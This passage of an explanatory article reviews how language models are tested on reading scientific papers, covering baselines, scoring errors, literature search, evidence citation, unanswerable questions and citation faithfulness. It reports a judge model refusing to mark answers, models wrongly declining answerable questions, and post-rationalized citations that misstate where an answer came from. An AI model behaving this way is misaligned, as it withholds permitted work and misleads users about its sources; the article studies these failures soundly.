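| Gemini Pro | 28.3 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
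| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 45.7 |

GPT-4o scored higher with only the question than any of the open models did with the full text. A ranking based only on full-text scores would therefore be weak evidence of which model uses the text best.

A large gain can be misleading too. Llama 3.1 8B had a ROUGE score of only 1.7 from the question alone, and rose by 22 points when it also got the title and abstract, which seldom contain the answer. With only the question, it may have declined to answer or produced something unusable. If so, much of its 25-point gain from the full text comes from giving a usable answer rather than from finding the answer in the paper.

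Retrieval looks more helpful in the conference version than in the judges' ratings in the preprint, especially for the strongest models. In the conference version, Singh and colleagues averaged only ROUGE, BLEURT and BERTScore, which mainly measure similarity to the authors' wording. Most models scored higher with retrieved passages. Singh and colleagues concluded that every model did, but their tables show four that scored lower with the passages than with the question alone, including Phi-2, which fell from 28.8 to 17.4.

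### The 25-point gain for Vicuna 7B

In their preprint, Singh and colleagues highlight Vicuna 7B, a small open model from 2023, as gaining the most from the paper's text. Its average rose from 21.3 with the question alone to 46.5 with the full text. They take this 25-point gain as a sign that the model uses the text effectively.

The gain is probably much smaller, because the closed-book average appears to mix two scales. The preprint's detailed table gives Vicuna 7B a BLEURT of 0.3 and a BERTScore of 0.4 without the paper, and 29.0 and 52.3 with the full text. Both metrics are often reported from 0 to 1, and the closed-book values seem to have been left on that scale while the full-text values were multiplied by 100. Averaging 0.3 and 0.4 with the other four closed-book scores gives exactly the printed average of 21.3.

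The conference version supports this reading. Its closed-book table gives Vicuna 7B a BLEURT of 27.4 and a BERTScore of 42.9. The ROUGE scores match in the two versions, so these are almost certainly the same answers. With the values from Singh and colleagues' conference tables, the closed-book average is

(7.0 + 27.4 + 42.9 + 53.1 + 29.9 + 37.2) / 6 = 32.9,

and the gain falls from 25.1 to 13.5 points.

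At least seven other models have the same problem. The table shows their closed-book averages and gains, both as printed and as recalculated from the conference version.

| Model | Question only, printed | Question only, recalculated | Full text | Gain, printed | Gain, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 21.3 | 32.9 | 46.5 | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| Galactica | 14.5 | 28.6 | 43.1 | 28.6 | 14.5 |
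| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 26.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 27.7 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 28.1 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 17.8 | 2.3 |
| Falcon Instruct 7B | 28.5 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 13.8 | −1.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 29.2 | 44.6 | 42.1 | 12.9 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 29.7 | 45.4 | 42.3 | 12.6 | −3.1 |

The correction is an inference from the two sets of tables, not something the researchers have announced. If it is right, only Vicuna 7B and Galactica gained much from the full text. Three of the other models gained less than five points, and the averages of the remaining three fell. (Galactica's gain is larger than Vicuna 7B's in both columns, but Singh and colleagues measured improvement from the better of the two setups without the body of the paper, and Galactica already scored 41.8 with the title and abstract.)

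Even the corrected gain of 13.5 points doesn't measure Vicuna 7B's reading alone, because Llama 3.1 70B selected Vicuna's full-text answers. The gain also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. From the closed-book setup to the full-text one, Llama 3.1 70B's ratings of Vicuna 7B rose by 8 points, while GPT-4o's rose by 28. The two judges differed mainly on the closed-book answers, which Llama rated at 53 and GPT-4o at 30.

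### People and GPT-4 on 28 questions

Singh and colleagues also compared GPT-4's answers to 28 of the questions with answers that one of the researchers wrote after reading each paper. They judged the answers on completeness, factual accuracy and clarity. They preferred the human answer 8 times and GPT-4's 6 times, rated the two equal 9 times, and found both unsatisfactory 5 times.

These data are paired too, so only the 14 questions with a clear winner help to separate the two. McNemar's statistic is (8 − 6)² / 14 = 0.29, far below 3.84, so the comparison doesn't show that either was better. The person was also not an expert on every paper. GPT-4 won mostly on papers outside the researchers' own areas and lost mainly because of factual errors.

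The automatic scores often disagreed with the researchers' preferences. On the six questions where the researchers preferred GPT-4's answer, the human answers still had a higher average on ROUGE, BLEURT and BERTScore, 38.5 against 37.0. With so few questions this could be chance, but it is another reason not to rely on small differences in these scores.

### With the figure, with the paper, or with only a search tool

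None of SCIDQA's setups require the model to find the right paper. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 1,900 biology research tasks, adds a version that does. People with biology PhDs, or working towards them, wrote questions about 101 figures and 100 tables from papers. The task for each figure or table has three versions, in which the model gets an image of it, the PDF of the whole paper, or nothing, so that it has to find the paper itself.

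The question writers had to ensure that each question could be answered only from the figure or table, not from the main text or another source. This removes a common shortcut, since papers often describe a figure's main result in words. Reviewers then checked that each question contained enough information to identify the right paper.

Scores were lower with the PDF than with the image, and lower still when the model had to search. The best results come from the *LABBench2* leaderboard, which is run by Edison Scientific, the company that created the test.

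| Supplied to the model | Figures: best score | Tables: best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the figure or table | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| PDF of the whole paper | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Nothing, so the model has to search | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

GPT-5.2 scored highest on all three versions of the figure task. It answered 67 of the 101 questions correctly when given the image, 65 when it had to find the figure in the paper's PDF, and 43 when it had to find the paper first. Most of its errors with the PDF probably came from misreading the figure, since it also got a third of the questions wrong when given the image.

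The two-question difference between the image and the PDF is too small to mean much. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, an entry in a public collection of tests, reports a June 2026 repeat of part of the experiment. GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of the figure questions right from the image without tools, compared with 56.4% in the original run, a difference of four questions with the same setup. The totals also don't show whether the model got the same questions right from the image and the PDF. It got 67 of 101 right with the image and 65 with the PDF, so anywhere from 2 to 36 questions could have been right only with the image.

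If we assume that GPT-5.2 answered correctly only when it found the paper, and that it then did as well as it did when given the PDF, it found the paper for 42.6 / 64.4 = 66% of the figure questions. The same calculation gives 80% for tables, though it mixes results from two models. The true percentages may be higher, because a web search can bring up a paper's text without a readable copy of its figures. Laurent and colleagues similarly found that models with search tools had become better at finding papers, but that getting information out of the papers was still a major bottleneck.

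Tools made less difference when the model had the paper. Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)* compares five models on the 100 table questions with the PDF attached.

| Model | Without tools | With tools and high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 82% | 80% |

The tools were mainly web search and code execution. The runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting, so part of any improvement may come from the extra reasoning. With 100 questions, the standard error of each score is about four points, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. The runs were done in February and March 2026, and newer models may do better.

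### LitQA3 and questions whose papers are out of reach

LABBench2 also includes LitQA3, a set of 168 open questions that require a model to find a particular paper and reason over its full text. Without tools, this is a closed-book test. Laurent and colleagues found that tools helped substantially, as one would expect if the models haven't memorized most of the answers. GPT-5.2 Pro has the best result in the Edison Scientific table, at 85.1%.

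The ordinary GPT-5.2 with tools originally scored 81.5%, and Inspect Evals reports 79.9% for the June rerun. The rerun score leaves out nine questions because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to mark the answers. Counting those as wrong would lower the score to 75.6%. A comparison between setups should therefore use only the questions that the judge marked in both.

The gap between a model's scores with and without tools depends on how well it reads, how well it searches, and whether it can open the paper it finds. Search and access can matter a lot. In SuppQA2, another part of the test, the answers are in supplementary files such as spreadsheets, and the best model got only 36.8% right.

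*AstaBench*, a collection of tests for research agents from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, removes some of this variation by offering agents the same search tools and collection of papers. It also uses LitQA2-FullText, a subset of LitQA2, the older multiple-choice version of LitQA3. The subset includes only questions whose papers have open full text in Ai2's index, so an agent can't fail because the paper is behind a paywall. This doesn't control for memory, and open papers are probably more common in training data than closed ones, so a closed-book run on the same subset is still necessary.

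### Finding and interpreting 102 articles

Access to the articles made a large difference in a test from November 2026. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tools with a published review of research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The review covers 102 articles that use the term. It classes 18 as substantial, because the plume is central to the article or its argument, and 84 as passing mentions. The researchers first measured how many of the articles the tools could find, then supplied all 102 as PDFs and measured how well the tools interpreted them.

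Five tools searched for the 102 articles containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume". OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42, ChatGPT's Deep Research mode 40, Gemini's 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 15, and Claude's web version 7. Together they found 57. Gemini reported another 19 without naming them, so the researchers couldn't check them.

They then ran the two coding agents with the same prompt, without and with a login to a university library. With the login, Codex's count rose from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. The models were the same in both runs, so lack of access explains most of what they had missed. Much of the gap between the tools without the login arose because some websites blocked Claude Code but admitted Codex, so comparing only those runs would have made Codex look nearly three times as good at finding literature.

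Al Kalbani and colleagues give only the totals, but these are enough to put a lower limit on McNemar's statistic. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles before the login and 82 after it, so it must have found at least 22 both times. The statistic is lowest if the overlap was exactly 22. In that case, Codex found 60 articles only after the login and 20 only before it, which gives 40² / 80 = 20. For Claude Code the minimum is about 44. Articles from one publisher tend to become available together, so the results aren't fully independent, but the gains are very large.

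Even with the login, the agents missed about a fifth of the articles, and Claude Code found only 39% of the articles from before 2000. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, so a search for a phrase can't match their text.

For the interpretation step, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded documents) worked from all 102 PDFs without web access. Each filled in a database with one row per article.

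| Result | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles classed correctly (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial (of 84) | 66 | 65 | 34 |
| All articles classed correctly | 35% | 36% | 67% |
| Quotations that match the article word for word | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |

The perfect scores on the 18 substantial articles overstate the tools' accuracy. Codex classed 84 of the 102 articles as substantial, and a random selection of 84 would include all 18 about 2% of the time. A program that called every article a passing mention would have been right 82% of the time, much more often than any of the three tools. However, the benchmark is the published review's classification, and how central a term is to an article is partly a matter of judgement.

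Supplying the PDFs therefore removed the need to find the articles, but the tools still had trouble interpreting them. Anyone who uses one tool for both tasks faces both problems. Without a guaranteed library login, the five tools had found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles, so even a tool that interpreted every article perfectly would have missed at least a third of the most important sources.

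The three tools mostly copied text accurately when they wrote reviews from the same 102 PDFs, but one error suggests that a tool given documents may still draw on other sources. NotebookLM attributed a sentence to an article that doesn't contain it. The sentence appears word for word in a referee's published comment on the manuscript, and that comment was not among the PDFs. NotebookLM may have reproduced it from the model's training data, even though the instructions forbade outside knowledge.

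## Asking for evidence, and for a refusal when there is none

A model that answers "GROBID" could have remembered the tool, guessed it or found it in the paper. If the model also has to point to the sentence that names the tool, a tester can check whether that sentence supports the answer. Users can make the same check, and they need it more because they don't have a reference answer. These tests measure grounding, which is whether an answer rests on identifiable text in the supplied source.

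### Scoring the answer and the evidence

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, number the lines of the text and tell the model to return an answer with the numbers of all the lines that support it. They call this evidence-based generation. Answer accuracy measures whether the answer matches the reference answer, and evidence accuracy measures whether the model cited the lines that annotators marked. Joint accuracy counts a question as correct only if both the answer and the evidence are correct.

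Suppose the question is how many of PeerQA's questions with marked evidence the researchers left out of their experiments. Line 120 of the paper gives the number with marked evidence (414), and line 305 gives the number they used (383). The answer is 31, and both lines are the evidence.

| Response | Answer | Evidence | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, citing lines 120 and 305 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 31, citing line 120 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
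| 797, citing lines 120 and 305 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 31, citing every line in the paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the strict rule that Banerjee and colleagues used for news questions. The model has to cite every marked line, but it is not penalised for citing extra ones. Their test on scientific papers scores evidence with F1, which does penalise extra lines.

A tester has to work out joint accuracy question by question. If a model gets 80% of the answers and 60% of the evidence right, its joint accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

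### Questions that need several news articles

Banerjee and colleagues first used MultiHop-RAG, a collection of 609 news articles with questions that each depend on two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks and ranked these with an embedding model. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the 2,255 questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

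An ordinary search could produce a gap of this size. In a sample of 50 questions, the top ten chunks contained about half of the individual facts. If the search has a 50% chance of finding each fact, independently of the others, it will find at least one of two facts for 75% of questions and both for 25%. With three facts, it will find at least one for 87.5% of questions and all three for 12.5%.

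Three models then answered the 50 sampled questions. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Answer, 10 chunks | Answer, 200 chunks | Answer, full articles | Joint, full articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 76 | 86 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 74 | 82 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 66 | 78 | 28 |

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between chunks and full articles isn't fair. With full articles, the model received every article that held a needed fact, plus 20 others, while the search program had to choose from all 609. The gap of 26 to 34 points at ten chunks therefore partly reflects the difficulty of finding the right articles. With 200 chunks, the search found all the facts for 90% of the questions, and the gap shrank to between 8 and 12 points. The order of the chunks may explain some of the remaining gap, since Laitenberger and colleagues found that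 order matters when a prompt contains many chunks.

The last column shows how often a model answered correctly without citing complete evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited all the marked lines for only 8%.

Joint scores with retrieved chunks are harder to interpret. With only four chunks, GPT-5's joint accuracy was 34%, higher than with full articles, although the search had found all the facts for just 14% of the questions. Some answers must have passed with incomplete evidence, probably because a fact the search missed has no line in the prompt, so the rule didn't require the model to cite it.

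Asking for evidence can also change the answers. When models were given full articles, asking for evidence raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer accuracy from 68% to 82% and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 80% to 78%. In a larger run with 200 questions, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 75% to 54%. A tester who compares two setups should therefore ask for evidence in both or in neither.

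### One paper among eleven

Banerjee and colleagues adapted QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers that assume the reader knows which paper is meant. In their version, QASPER-MP, each question comes with the right paper and ten others, and identifies the right one by an author's name or two or three words from its title. In one setup, the model received all eleven papers. In the other, it received three paragraphs that a search program had picked from the same eleven papers, so this time the comparison was fair in its choice of source papers. The paragraphs came either as a plain list or grouped under their paper's title and abstract.

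GPT-5 scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the average scores on the 38 answerable questions and how often each model wrongly called them unanswerable.

| Model | Full papers | Best retrieval | Refused, full papers | Refused, plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 | 13% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 13% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 18% | 37% |
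| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 | 16% | 40% |

All five models did better with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13, but these differences amount to only a few questions. GPT-5 answered two more of the 38 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered five more.

The test also included 12 unanswerable questions, which hid much of the gap between full papers and retrieval. When the search missed the right paragraph, the model received only irrelevant text and sensibly declined to answer. The system lost a point for declining an answerable question but gained one for declining an unanswerable question, even though it might have declined whether or not the paper contained the answer. With the full papers, GPT-5 got about two more points on the answerable questions than with retrieval but six fewer on the unanswerable ones, so its score on all 50 questions was 0.48 with the full papers and 0.55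 with retrieval. The other four models still scored between 0.01 and 0.10 higher overall with the full papers.

A scoring error may explain part of GPT-5's reversal. With the full papers, it declined to answer 4 of the 12 unanswerable questions, but the judge gave it credit for only one of those refusals, although the judge's instructions were to give each a full point.

Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test with three open models and 150 answerable questions. Scores were again higher with the full papers, by 0.07 to 0.24, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the original 38 questions. The size of the difference is less certain, because GPT-5 scored 0.757 with the full papers on the larger set, compared with 0.605 on the original 38.

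Two details of the setup also make the size of the gap uncertain. The limit of three paragraphs is low, and a higher one might have closed some of the gap. Banerjee and colleagues report a median combined length of about 32,000 characters for the eleven papers. That is under 3,000 characters per paper, or roughly a page, so either the figure is wrong or the papers were far from complete.

Banerjee and colleagues had the search choose ten paragraphs from all 281 papers in the collection. Adding each paper's title to its paragraphs before ranking them raised the share of questions for which the search found all the evidence from 43.5% to 61.0%, and raised five models' scores on answerable questions by 0.03 to 0.13. In PeerQA, titles had improved most search programs by only one to three points. That makes sense, because all the passages there came from one paper, while here the title helps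 to find the right paper. Even with titles, scores with retrieval stayed 0.04 to 0.15 below scores with the eleven papers in full.

The study's title places the bottleneck in retrieval rather than reading, but its results only partly support this. Giving the five models the full papers instead of the retrieved paragraphs raised their scores by at most 0.13. Even with the right paper in the prompt, they fell 0.30 to 0.41 short of a full score, whether because they misread it, picked the wrong paper, declined to answer, or disagreed with the reference answer.

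### Making and scoring unanswerable questions

Some unanswerable questions arise naturally. QASPER's question writers had read only the abstract, so they sometimes asked about things the paper never mentions. These questions are realistic, but an annotator who overlooks the answer in the paper will wrongly label the question unanswerable.

A tester can also write such questions deliberately, by asking for a detail the paper leaves out or by including a false premise. For example, the tester might ask how the placebo group fared in a trial that didn't have one. The best reply then points out the mistake instead of just refusing to answer. A third method is to delete the evidence for an answerable question, but this fails if the rest of the paper repeats or implies the information.

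A single overall score can reward very poor behaviour on a test with unanswerable questions. Suppose one system refuses every question. Another always answers, and gets 80% of the answerable questions right. A third correctly answers 70% of the answerable questions and declines 70% of the unanswerable ones. Their overall scores depend on the mix of questions:

| Share of unanswerable questions | Always refuses | Always answers | Does some of each |
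|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 70% |
| 24%, as in QASPER-MP | 24% | 61% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 70% |

The system that never refuses ranks first when few of the questions are unanswerable, and the one that always refuses ranks first when many are. Neither would be much use to a reader who doesn't already know which questions the paper answers.

The remedy is to report accuracy on the answerable questions and the refusal rate on the unanswerable ones separately. Averaging the two gives 50%, 40% and 70% in this example. This ranks the third system first, but a system that refuses every question still scores 50%. PeerQA's answerability score is a similar compromise, since it averages an F1 score for each group.

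Counting refusals and wrong answers separately on the answerable questions also helps, because a refusal sends the user back to the paper and a wrong answer may not. In the retrieval setup, refusals after a failed search also need their own count, because they result from the search rather than the model.

### Checking that a quotation exists

In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) had models support their answers with quotations, which a program can check without a judge. Their test has 6,211 questions on 494 open-access papers in eight fields, from mathematics to history. Some questions ask for a single fact, some for an explanation, some require evidence from several sections, and some contain a false premise or ask about something the paper doesn't cover.

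The program searches the text of the paper for each quotation, after removing differences that PDF conversion tends to introduce, such as words split by hyphens or stray spaces. Imran and Solanky rejected using embeddings to compare meanings, because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass. A separate score measures whether the model cited every section it needed. Each section has several acceptable passages, and a model that cites two of three required sections gets two thirds of a point.

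Eight models answered a sample of 100 questions, and a Gemini model judged the answers from 1 to 5 against the expected ones.

| Model | Quotations found in the paper | Required sections cited | Score on false-premise and uncovered questions | Judge's score for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 90.2% | 78.3% | 4.97 |
| GLM 4.7 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 4.91 |
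| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 75.5% | 87.0% | 4.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% | 4.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 84.3% | 73.9% | 4.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.5% | 91.3% | 65.2% | 4.99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0% | 63.6% | 47.8% | 4.75 |

The judge gave all eight models similar scores, but the share of their quotations that were genuine ranged from 70.0% to 84.5%, and the share of required sections they cited ranged from 63.6% to 95.5%. GPT-OSS-120B came last on every measure in the table, yet the judge gave it 4.75 out of 5. The other seven models were within six percentage points of each other on genuine quotations, so they differed mainly in which sections they cited.

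The judge may have been right, since it compared each answer with the expected one, and a model can answer correctly and still misquote the paper. But it couldn't have detected an invented quotation, because it wasn't given the paper. When Imran and Solanky had earlier used it to rate how well the answers were grounded, it gave every model a perfect 5.

The program could also miss a genuine quotation. Models that could read PDFs received the original file, while the program searched a converted text in which the quoted passage might be damaged. Even when a quotation is genuine, the check doesn't show that it supports the answer.

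The score for false-premise and uncovered questions is a weak measure because a model gets full marks if it refuses or if all its quotations are genuine. A model that accepts the false premise and quotes real but irrelevant sentences would therefore pass. An earlier rule allowed only quotations from a prepared list, and replacing it raised the scores by about 65 points with no change in the models. The printed scores are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests that the sample had only 23 of these questions.

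Imran and Solanky work at Khoj, a company, and ran the models through Open Paper, a tool for chatting with papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, the expected answers and the lists of acceptable passages, and it also came first in the overall ranking. The judge, also a Gemini model, graded its own answers along with those of the other models. Imran and Solanky spot-checked the questions, but no experts in the eight fields validated them. They acknowledge most of these problems and plan to use judges from other developers.

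### When the text contradicts common knowledge

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether models ground their answers in a text that is plainly wrong. They hid two sentences in long passages from books, one stating that a character is vegan and the other that Brandade is a fish dish. The model had to work out who can't eat Brandade and cite both sentences. In the contradictory version, the second sentence was false, for example stating that falafel contains minced lamb.

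The false sentences lowered average answer accuracy from 76.2% to 69.2% and joint accuracy from 49.9% to 44.0%. The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed least, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer accuracy fell by about 16 points. The gap between the two averages narrowed slightly, from 26.3 to 25.2 points, although Banerjee and colleagues say it widens under contradiction.

An incomplete citation may sometimes accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. In the version without a contradiction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the vegan character 64.6% of the time but the one about the dish only 21.4% of the time. If it already knew that Brandade contains fish, it didn't need the sentence about the dish. This explanation works less well for the false sentences, which models should have needed more because they contradicted what the models already knew. On average, models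 cited these sentences about five percentage points less often.

### Whether the model used the passage it cites

In a correct citation, the passage supports the answer, but the model may have answered from memory and then looked for a matching passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it, so a faithful citation can look identical to an unfaithful one.

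To look for post-rationalization, they had Command R+, a model built for citing sources, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant to the question, and 12% when it was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how often it cited the altered passage and subtracted how often it cited the same passage without the added words. On two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, about one citation in seven moved to the altered passage. The rate was 9% on a third set and 3% on questions about other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the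 Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful.

These rates don't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the model may well have used the Ledger article the first time. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the added words, so a model that cites it could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often that explanation fits.

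A more direct test is to remove the cited lines and ask again. If a model that answered "GROBID" now replies that the paper doesn't name the tool, it probably needed those lines. If it gives the same answer, it may have used memory or another passage, or guessed. In a separate run, the tester should remove the same number of randomly chosen lines instead, because any change to the prompt can change an answer.

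Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, ran this test on an agent that searches a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things with linked text. They used 25 questions that the model couldn't answer without sources. The agent got 76% (19 questions) right at first, 36% after they removed the items it had cited, and 84% when they removed random items instead, so its citations usually mattered. But it still got 6 of those 19 questions right without the cited items, and its accuracy was 68% with only those items, so it had evidently also relied on things it didn't cite. The sample is small, and a knowledge graph is quite different from a scientific paper.

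Right-or-wrong scores miss smaller effects, so *SelfCite* (2025) measures the probability that the model assigns to its original statement. Suppose this is 0.9 with the whole paper, 0.3 without the cited sentences and 0.8 with only those sentences. The drop of 0.6 when the cited sentences are removed measures how necessary they are. The change of −0.1 when only those sentences are kept measures how close they are to being sufficient, and a value near or above zero is good. *SelfCite* adds the two numbers to get 0.5, which is also the difference between 0.8 and 0.3.

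*ContextCite* (2024) describes limits to finding an answer's source by removing sentences. If the model can already give the fact without the text, removing the sentence that states it has little effect, and the test finds no source. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for instance if "he" now refers to someone else.

If the model answers correctly in a closed-book run, the tester can change the cited lines instead of deleting them, as in the altered-text tests, and see whether the answer changes too.
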